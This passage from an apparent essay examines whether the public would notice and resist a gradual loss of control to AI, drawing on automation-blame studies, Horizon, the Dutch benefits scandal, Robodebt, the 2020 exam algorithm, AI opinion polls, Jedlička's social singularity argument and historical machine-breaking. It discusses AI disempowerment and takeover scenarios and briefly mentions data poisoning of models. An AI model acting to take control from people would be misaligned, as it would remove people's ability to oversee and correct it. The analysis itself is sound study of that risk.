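People may also blame someone who had nothing to do with the harm. Before the current AI boom, several researchers asked whether workers blamed foreigners for jobs that machines had taken. The political scientist Nicole Wu analyzed a 2016 national survey of Americans. She found that workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration, even after she accounted for other common explanations, such as party and education.

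Wu concluded that these workers were blaming the wrong cause. The survey supports this only indirectly, because it asked which policies they wanted, not whom they held responsible for lost jobs. When she weighted the analysis to match the population, she also found no clear link between automation risk and wanting to discourage outsourcing. Workers who blamed foreigners for taking their jobs might be expected to want that too.

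Telling people that automation threatens jobs does not necessarily change their political views. In 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments for the paper *No Rage Against the Machines*. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants who saw evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs remained opposed to trade and immigration. They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019).

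There is some evidence that information can help people whom automation has already hurt. In a later survey experiment, Americans who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them were more likely than others to favor nationalist policies, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them the cause. This suggests that some had been mistaken, and that a correction matters more to people who have lost something.

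The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in *Winners and Losers* (2021) that Americans' views on trade depend less on their own finances than on party loyalty and how they see other countries. In 2014, Democrats and Republicans were similarly positive about free trade agreements. By 2017–18, after Donald Trump had campaigned against such agreements, more than two-thirds of Democrats were positive about them, but barely one-third of Republicans were. The jobs of Democrats and Republicans could hardly have diverged so much in three or four years. If Mutz is right, a politician who blamed AI could change whom voters blame faster than any evidence about jobs could.

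News coverage can emphasize people over impersonal causes. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) studied press coverage of General Motors plant closings. Market forces were the most common explanation, appearing in 54% of the sample, compared with 45% for the company and 27% for government. But 32% of headlines named a politician, while only 6% mentioned market forces.

Even people who correctly identify automation as the cause of a job loss may not think anyone has wronged them, and so may have no grievance. In another US survey experiment, reading about automation did not increase support for government intervention, partly because people thought firms were justified in automating and did not consider it especially unfair to workers.

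### Jobs that never existed

The US labor market in 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace a loss to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

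The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". Ruth knew that her employer had replaced her with software, but the young woman who might have joined her department a year later would never have learned that she had missed out on a job. She would have had no dismissal letter and no former colleagues to compare notes with. She would have sent out applications and heard nothing back, as many applicants do in any year.

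She might also be wrong to blame AI. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the report, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", sounds much more certain, and some evidence supports it. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

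Other data are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment, but it did find 6.7% lower real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily. A worker whose raise is smaller than it would otherwise have been has even less evidence of harm from AI than a graduate who can't find a job.

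An invented example shows why graduates could not settle the question by looking at their own cases. Suppose that 20 of every 100 graduates would have been out of work without AI, and that 25 are out of work with it. If AI helped none of them find jobs, the chance that it is the reason a particular graduate is out of work is

(25% − 20%) / 25% = 20%

Scientists use the same kind of calculation for cancer in people exposed to radiation. If all 25 graduates blamed AI, 20 would be wrong, and if none did, 5 would miss the cause of a real injury. A court that required each graduate to show that AI was more likely than not the cause would reject every claim, including the 5 valid ones. Researchers can establish the harm only by comparing large groups, so the graduates would have to learn about it from them.

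### Whether AI changes the pattern

Recent warnings about AI have had little effect on how people think about their own work. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or whether they supported retraining programs.

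Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, had working-age adults in the United Kingdom try generative AI. Afterwards, participants viewed the technology more favourably and did not feel more at risk, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. People may want protection from economic change without blaming the technology they use.

Fear of automation has also led people toward collective action. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reports an experiment in which this fear led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union to protect their jobs instead of learning new skills or changing occupation. These findings are hard to reconcile with Zhang's results, though workers can say in a survey that they plan to join a union without ever doing so.

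These studies measure worry and policy support, which are poor measures of blame. A person can favor worker retraining without thinking anyone did wrong, or blame an AI company without wanting a government program.

### Named companies and executives

AI may be much easier to blame than earlier automation. Few laid-off factory workers could have named the company that made the robots, but many people know who makes ChatGPT, and when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users knew where to complain. AI executives have also publicly linked AI to job losses, which makes it easy to identify people who knew about the harm and went ahead anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That September, Marc Benioff of Salesforce said his company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI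 was doing more of the work.

This is a serious objection to the premise that people would fail to trace harm to AI. The experiments on discrimination support the objection, because people became angrier at an algorithm when they knew a person with a bad motive was behind it. A few famous executives could play that role for a whole industry, whether or not they were involved in a particular decision.

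People may therefore blame AI for more than it causes. An employer whose sales are falling has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because that makes the company look more modern. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Giving them scientific findings on the likely effects of automation reduced their concern. Those findings predate today's AI systems, so the study does not show that people would be wrong to worry now.

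Resistance could start from a mistaken accusation as easily as from an accurate one. Graduates who wrongly blamed AI for their unemployment could still march against AI companies and demand limits on what the companies' systems do. But mistaken accusations would make it easy for those companies to discredit accurate ones. The marchers might also settle for a payment like Ruth's dividend, which would leave the companies in control.

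## How long harm by automated public systems went unrecognized

Most experiments on blame asked strangers to judge an invented wrong, but public bodies have also harmed large numbers of real people with automated systems. Official inquiries have reconstructed when the victims complained and how long it took anyone to believe them. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed losses that never happened. The Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people on welfare for debts they did not owe. In England, an algorithm lowered pupils' exam grades in 2020. The English exam authorities backed down after four days, but the people in charge in the other cases took between four and twenty years to admit fault.

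### What the systems did

The Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed postmasters, whom it held responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. In September 1999 it began installing Horizon, accounting software developed by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Errors in the software sometimes made it show losses or gains that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the rollout, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Post Office made postmasters repay the false losses and, in England and Wales, prosecuted many of them itself. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

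The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, which is largest for those with the lowest incomes. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the authority looked for fraud. A self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, selected suspicious ones for officials to check by hand. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare provider.

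If officials found an error, such as a missing signature, they reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. As late as 2018, the country's highest administrative court ruled that a parent had no right to any allowance because €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill was unpaid. Parents suspected of "malice or gross negligence" had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and the authority could seize their cars or force them to sell their homes.

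Between 2012 and 2019, the authority applied that label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check later found it unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had only failed to record their reasons, so it does not show that 94% of these parents were honest. The number of victims is still in dispute. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims.

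Robodebt rested on a mistake in arithmetic. Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits, and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so her average is

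A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

If people who earn A$1,000 a fortnight get no benefit, the calculation makes it look as though she was overpaid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. She gets a bill for A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although she owes nothing. To avoid paying it, she has to find payslips that may be years old.

Welfare recipients faced more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts of this kind between 2015 and 2019, according to *Crude and cruel* (The Daily Aus, 2023). A Federal Court judge put the number of people affected at about 433,000.

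The government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and teachers instead gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the grades with an algorithm that compared them with the school's past results, as Springfield School's *How Ofqual Standardises Grades* explained. In a simplified example, a school's past results suggest that two of its 20 chemistry pupils should get an A, but its teachers propose five. The pupils ranked third, fourth and fifth each drop to a B, however good they are. Results for A levels, the exams that decide university places, came out on August 13. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades.

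### The dates compared

Some of the dates below are approximate, especially for the Dutch case, in which different groups of parents got into trouble at different times.

| | Horizon | Dutch benefits | Robodebt | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 1999–2000 | 2009 | 2015 | August 13, 2020 |
| Victims first complained | Almost at once | By 2010 | By 2016 | August 13, 2020 |
| What victims heard | Nobody else has this problem | Your papers are not in order | Prove that you don't owe the money | The model keeps grades fair |
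| Victims learned of others | 2009 | From 2010 in some groups, 2019 nationally | Around January 2017 | August 13, 2020 |
| Authorities admitted fault | December 2019 | June 2019 | November 2019 | August 17, 2020 |
| Time from harm to admission | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years | 4 days |

The first admissions were narrow. In December 2019 the Post Office settled a lawsuit with about 555 claimants and conceded that it had got things wrong with some postmasters. The Dutch minister's letter of June 2019 covered about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. By the time the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, the authorities had accepted that they had falsely accused thousands of parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, and its prime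 minister apologized in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official findings.

These totals could include the time victims took to recognize an injury, to realize that others had suffered it for the same reason, and to get the wider public to care.

### Victims who felt the harm at once

Most victims knew immediately that something bad had happened to them, because they were losing money, a business or a university place. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village post office near Banbury, called the Horizon helpdesk 256 times about problems with her accounts before auditors arrived in 2008. The Post Office suspended her and asked her for over £93,000. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as they had the system. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, these people had no trouble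 naming the harm but far more trouble assigning blame for it.

A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall might have miscounted, or an assistant might have stolen the money. Some postmasters suspected their staff or relatives who helped behind the counter, and some dismissed employees. Their grievance was real, but they blamed the wrong person. Even a postmaster who suspected the computer could not examine it, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the data.

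The criminal process then made the wrong explanation look true. Lawyers often advised accused postmasters to plead guilty to false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably mean prison. McDonald admitted false accounting and later, on her barrister's advice, theft as well. She received an 18-month sentence. Anyone who read about her case would have seen a confession and had little reason to doubt it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard from people who faced abuse in their communities, and neighbors often avoided even postmasters who had been acquitted. McDonald now lives in the United States, where only her immediate family knows what happened.

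Like the Chicago women whom police strip-searched, people can know they are innocent and still feel too ashamed to look for others in the same position.

Some victims probably did not know they had been harmed. The Australian government collected about A$750 million from about 381,000 people, and some of them must have paid because they assumed its calculation was correct. Others will have paid because they were frightened or couldn't find their payslips, and the totals do not separate these groups. A postmaster who made up an occasional £50 shortfall from the till of her own shop might never have suspected the software. In 2025, more than five years after the courts found Horizon unreliable, the inquiry still expected at least hundreds of new claimants within months. Some of them may only just have realized what had happened, although people also put off claims because they distrust the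 process.

### Learning that others had the same problem

Martin Griffiths ran a post office in Ellesmere Port for years without difficulty, until growing shortfalls appeared in about 2009. His family told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the helpdesk made him feel he was the only person with such problems. Many other postmasters made the same complaint. When his sister told him that others had the same problems and had formed an organization, he was too depressed to respond. His parents spent their savings of about £62,000 repaying the supposed losses. Griffiths took his own life in 2013.

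The members of the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance came together in 2009, about ten years after the first complaints and a few months after a trade magazine published the stories of seven postmasters. Until then, postmasters who lived far apart had no easy way to discover a pattern.

Finding a few other postmasters with shortfalls was also not enough to prove that the software was at fault. If theft and ordinary mistakes caused a serious unexplained shortfall in 0.2% of branches each year, a network of 12,000 branches would have 240 such shortfalls over ten years. If software errors raised the rate to 1%, it would have 1,200. A postmaster who found seven others could not tell which rate applied, because both would produce far more than eight cases. Someone would have to count all the shortfalls and compare the number with the years before the new system. The Post Office had the records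 to attempt this, but the postmasters did not.

Dutch parents often couldn't work out what they had done wrong, let alone whether others had done the same. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to 232 families who used one childminding agency. It asked them for evidence and rejected most of what they sent without saying which documents were missing. Many objected, and some waited more than two years for an answer. A lawyer who represented some of the families took their case to the National Ombudsman in 2016. The Ombudsman twice referred her back to the authority's complaints department before opening an investigation that November.

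His report of August 2017 supported the families, but ministers and senior officials still saw a single case that they had since put right. When the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, was asked in parliament whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, he replied that there was no evidence of it. He later called this answer "idiotic". By then, the families and their lawyer knew that they shared a cause, but the people with access to the national figures had not looked for a wider pattern.

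Australians affected by Robodebt found one another much faster. The government expanded the scheme during 2016, and around the turn of the year volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, where people posted their stories. The averaging error was easy to understand once explained, and anyone who had worked for only part of a year could check it against their payslips. Isolation therefore can't explain why the scheme continued for almost three more years.

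### When other people began to care

By the end of 2016, Robodebt had attracted heavy public criticism, but many Australians had little sympathy for people the government accused of taking too much welfare. That December the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, said on television that the government would track down people with welfare debts and that some might go to prison. A few months later, the government gave a newspaper details from the file of a woman who had criticized the welfare agency in print. Such treatment could easily discourage others from complaining.

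People also won individual cases without stopping the scheme. Schneider (2023) reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the official inquiry described a scheme known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging many times, but the lower tier of the tribunal did not publish its decisions. The government could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same kind of bill to others.

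In the Netherlands, politicians from several parties had called for strict enforcement. In 2013 the public learned that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits, and the government tightened its checks in response. When Wiebes began to have doubts about another group of parents, he met with the officials handling their cases and left with the impression that the parents were "thoroughly malicious". Ministers had received letters from parents facing demands that ranged from about €8,000 to more than €30,000, but they tended to read such letters as information about fraud.

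The authority's targets may have made the harm look like success. From 2013 it received an extra €25 million for checks, which it had to recoup every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Wrongly refusing an honest parent would presumably have helped it meet that target just as well as refusing a fraudster. This is a small version of the problem with measurable goals that Christiano described.

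On May 28, 2019, reporters from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the finance ministry about its evidence against the childminding agency. Officials checked and found that an early warning they had relied on did not exist in the form they had described to parliament. By June 4 they had concluded that the parents were right. The ministry had needed a reason to check more than it needed new facts, since an official had recommended compensating the families more than two years earlier, in a memo that never reached the minister.

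Widespread anger about Horizon came more than four years after the facts were available. The postmasters won two judgments in 2019, and appeal courts began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021. Newspapers covered all this, but most people paid little attention until ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in January 2024. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the public fervor that followed, and within months Parliament passed a law that cleared most of the remaining postmasters. Viewers seem to have responded to seeing particular people lose their homes and reputations, which a court judgment about software defects does not convey.

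Despite the anger, in July 2026 the government was still slow to review about 100 other prosecutions of postmasters, which the benefits ministry had brought with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### Why the exam case took four days

Pupils across England all received their results on the morning of August 13, 2020. They could compare them within minutes, so nobody could tell a disappointed pupil that she was the only one. The Post Office and the Dutch tax authority, by contrast, dealt with people one at a time or in small groups over many years.

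Pupils could also compare the algorithm's grades with their teachers'. Schools could not reveal the teachers' grades before results day, but pupils could ask for them afterward, and many already knew the grades that teachers had predicted for their university applications. Postmasters, by contrast, had no second set of accounts that the Post Office would accept.

Ofqual did not hide its use of an algorithm either. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), it had told schools to expect some adjustment to their grades, and it published a long technical account on results day. Pupils therefore knew whom and what to blame. Algorithms tend to provoke less outrage than people do in experiments, but some of these pupils were angry enough to chant abuse of the algorithm outside the education ministry. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm"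 had almost derailed their grades, a phrase that drew attention away from the people who had ordered and approved the algorithm.

Nobody accused the pupils of doing anything wrong, but in the other cases the authorities assumed that the victims were at fault and left them to prove otherwise. The Post Office told courts that Horizon was reliable, Dutch officials doubted parents' documents, and Australians had to disprove debts that a computer had calculated. When he received the Australian inquiry's report as prime minister, Albanese (2023, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*) quoted its finding that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". People who feel like criminals are less likely to compare their experiences in public.

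Several other differences made the exam case easier. Scotland had used a similar method, published its results nine days before England and abandoned the method on August 11, so English pupils already knew that a government could back down. University places would fill within days, so delay would hurt everyone. The government also had a simple remedy. It could give each pupil the teacher's grade wherever it was higher, as it did on August 17, without first examining hundreds of thousands of cases. Dutch officials, by contrast, worried for months that paying one group of parents would oblige them to pay many others. Four cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference mattered.

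People also did not need an accurate diagnosis to protest quickly. Many believed the model had mainly marked down poorer pupils, but Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups. The model had lowered better-off pupils' results more at the top two grades and poorer pupils' results more at lower grades. Critics had a better case about class size, because the model relied more on teachers' grades where few pupils took a subject, which was more common in private schools. Some teachers had also been generous, and after the reversal the share of top A-level grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Some pupils who felt cheated had therefore lost a grade they would probably not have earned in an exam. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains the reversal more cautiously, saying that the calculated grades "did not command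 public confidence".

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several of the protections that English pupils had by chance. It wanted departments to announce when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also called for the publication of important tribunal decisions and for officials to stop collecting a debt while someone was disputing it. These recommendations would mostly help people who already felt harmed to find the cause, and none would make someone like Ruth feel harmed.

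### How far the cases apply to a loss of control

All of these systems were simple compared with the AI that runs Ruth's city, and people made most of the harmful choices. Robodebt divided a number by 26. Dutch officials, not the risk model, decided to reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small error, even though their own lawyer had advised that a more proportionate approach was possible. When the Dutch parliament created the benefits system in 2005, it left out a hardship clause, partly because the government wanted the tax authority to operate like a machine. An inquiry could trace each of these decisions to an office and often to a named person, which might not be possible after a gradual loss of control to AI.

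The victims also had help from people who did not depend on the systems. Reporters asked for evidence, lawyers gathered claimants, and judges eventually ruled against the authorities. These institutions were unreliable. Criminal courts convicted postmasters for more than a decade, and the highest Dutch administrative court supported the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. But the courts could change their minds when they saw new evidence, and that evidence survived in logs, memos and old payslips that a person could read.

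The choice of cases may make recognition look slower or more certain than it is. Governments rarely hold inquiries into errors that an office corrects within a week, so most automated mistakes that people discover probably last for less time than Horizon's did. Harms that nobody ever discovers don't lead to inquiries either, so they are missing from the table.

The largest difference from a loss of control to AI is that the victims in these cases lost things they wanted to keep. Postmasters felt the harm almost at once and still needed twenty years to get an admission. People who lost influence without losing money would first have to recognize the injury, and would then face the same isolation, missing records and official confidence in the system. In the exam case, teachers had written down their own judgments before the algorithm changed them, and a similar record could help here. If officials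 in Ruth's city recorded what they would decide before they saw the system's recommendation, residents could see how often the two differed and which one took effect. The city would have to start while it still had officials who could run a bus network themselves.

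## Whether today's public alarm about AI would carry over

Most Americans in 2026 were already worried about AI, although none lived in a city run like Ruth's. Their worry is the most serious objection to the argument that the public would never resist. People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and that humans must stay in charge of it seem unlikely to lose control without noticing or minding. But the objection holds only if that worry would later become a grievance.

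### What the polls found

In an AP-NORC Center survey in late September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the same month, interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" About 38% of Americans said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%.

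A single poll can mislead, because small changes in wording can shift the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It uses only surveys with random samples and excludes online polls that anyone can join. One such online poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while a survey with a random sample found 3%. The table shows three of the five surveys alongside the AP-NORC poll.

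| Poll | Adults surveyed | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | Effect on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
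| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | Effect on society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. The trend is less clear. In 2021, about two Americans were mainly concerned about AI for every one who was mainly excited, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. But the share who expected more harm than good hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite prominent warnings about rogue AI systems. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

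If worry about AI becomes partisan, it may depend on what party leaders say, as Mutz argued about free trade. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

People outside the United States are often more hopeful. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America tended to be excited about AI products, while Europeans and North Americans tended to be nervous. Overall, about as many people felt excited as nervous, many felt both, and attitudes had changed little since 2023. The objection based on public alarm is therefore much stronger for the United States than for most of the world.

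### What people say about losing control

Some pollsters have asked about control directly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, so respondents were not simply endorsing every worthy aim, which is easy to do in a survey.

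People seem to have more visible dangers in mind than what happened to Ruth, whose city was not attacked by people using AI or by an AI system acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

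*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) came closer to covering a quiet loss of control. It found that 55% of US adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. Among chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These users were describing their own past experience. But 51% said they had felt lazy or taken easy shortcuts at least some of the time, which suggests that many blamed themselves, as accident victims often do.

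A majority of Americans also told Pew Research Center (2025) that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. That could mean a say in how a city council uses AI to plan bus routes, or just a way to turn off AI summaries in a search engine. None of these questions covers whether people could still change course if they wanted to.

### Jedlička's case for early conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that conflict over AI could start before AI is capable of taking control. He criticizes the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, accumulate until society collapses. In both, he says, each change always reinforces the next. He thinks they neglect feedback in the other direction, in which people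 see what is happening and push back, and so treat people as "relatively static onlookers".

His first reason to expect resistance is that people act on their interpretation of events. If depositors believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The public's reaction to AI will likewise depend on what people think it is doing to them, whether or not they are right. A city's residents could therefore rebel against its software years before the software had much power.

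Jedlička also argues that organizations can turn such beliefs into action. Karl Marx's theory of class conflict gave workers' movements a common cause and their opponents something to organize against, so it changed the society it described. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI, in which "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, would defend it against "anti-AI radicals" who had lost jobs or autonomy. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the workers earlier machines replaced.

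Another part of the argument relies on what psychologists call reactance. When people think somebody is threatening a freedom they value, they feel driven to restore it. An assistant that gave Ruth too many instructions might make her want to disobey. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička cites an experiment in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and he expects some adults to prefer AI companions to people. Some users already behaved like his loyalists when they protested OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

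Countries would also change at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labor protections could soften the effect of job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. If he is right, people elsewhere could see what they had given up by looking at a country that kept its human officials.

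He calls the result a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms civilization. A social singularity would occur when people's expectation of that point became powerful enough to redirect AI development. Warnings of a takeover could then lead people to prevent it.

Jedlička makes a good case that a loss of control would not go as smoothly as the gradual scenarios suggest, but he doesn't estimate how likely conflict is. He concedes that events could follow those scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. The radicals he describes also emerge only if governments fail to compensate people for their losses, for example through redistribution or protected jobs. Ruth's dividend is that kind of compensation. Reactance also requires people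 to perceive a threat to their freedom, and Ruth never perceives one.

His argument is stronger for the years before Ruth's story begins, when her city had to go through layoffs and somebody had to create and fund the dividend. If employers replaced people faster than governments could agree on payments, conflict might break out before anyone became comfortable enough to ignore a loss of power.

### Sleepwalk bias

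The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a more general reason for doubt in a 2016 essay. He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, an error he called "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution, but many governments later introduced pensions and social insurance. Before 2000, experts warned that computers would misread the new year's date. Companies and governments spent large sums fixing their software, and little went wrong.

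A simple calculation shows how large this error could be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that present trends would end in a loss of control if nobody intervened. If there is a 30% chance that people would fail to intervene in time, the risk is

0.50 × 0.30 = 15%

A forecaster who forgets the second number overstates the danger by more than three times.

But that second number depends on whether people notice the problem, and the date bug was unusually easy to notice. Programmers could find the fault, everyone knew the deadline, and each company would suffer if its own systems failed. Climate change has none of these advantages, and emissions kept rising for decades after scientists warned about it. Governments often act only after visible damage, as they did when they tightened airport security after the September 11 attacks. A city that lost control without any damage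 might never be prompted to act.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

Jedlička's main historical examples are two waves of machine-breaking in England. The first began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, where stocking makers smashed the frames that some employers used to produce cheap, inferior goods. Workers who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked shearing machines in Yorkshire, and others attacked power looms in Lancashire. The machine-breakers signed letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Yorkshire's cloth workers had first asked Parliament to enforce old laws against some of the machines, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers to stop it.

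The second wave began in Kent in 1830, when farm laborers destroyed threshing machines. Beating grain from the stalks by hand had given them much of their winter work. They sent threats signed "Captain Swing", and the riots spread across southern England within months. The authorities executed 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but he cites the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who thought the Swing rioters had kept many threshing machines out of use for years.

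Both groups knew what they had lost and whom to blame, and they acted while the machines were still spreading. This supports Jedlička's view that resistance can come early. But they were defending their wages, some of them to avoid going hungry, so their revolts are better evidence about absolute disempowerment than about Ruth.

In a 2020 study of the Swing riots, the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that places with more threshing machines had more riots. To check that the machines were the cause, they used differences in soil, since heavy soils suited wheat and farmers there had more reason to buy the machines. They also found that the machines caused fewer riots where laborers could get other work, and more where landowners had fenced off common land and left laborers poorer. People broke machines most readily when they had nothing to replace what they had lost to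 the machines, which fits both Jedlička's warning about uncompensated losses and the argument that comfort prevents revolt.

### What people are protesting about

Protesters against AI in the 2020s have had different aims. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios could not require them to use it. In September 2025, activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London to demand a halt to development of the most advanced AI. Jedlička also mentions attempts at data poisoning, in which people plant misleading material online to damage the models that train on it.

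Most of these protests have been small. The photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. Jedlička himself says current protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI.

Disputes over data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, have become prominent in elections, and part of the opposition is about money. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, and 21% named job losses.

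Voters like Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, also worry about jobs. He told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock.

An AI company could settle many of these complaints by paying people's electricity bills and replacing their wages, and then nobody would be protesting about control. The writers are an exception, because they demanded both money and a say in how their employers used AI. Movements can also change their aims. A group that formed to oppose a data center would already have members, funds and a mailing list if it later wanted to challenge how the city used AI.

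### When the feared event does not come

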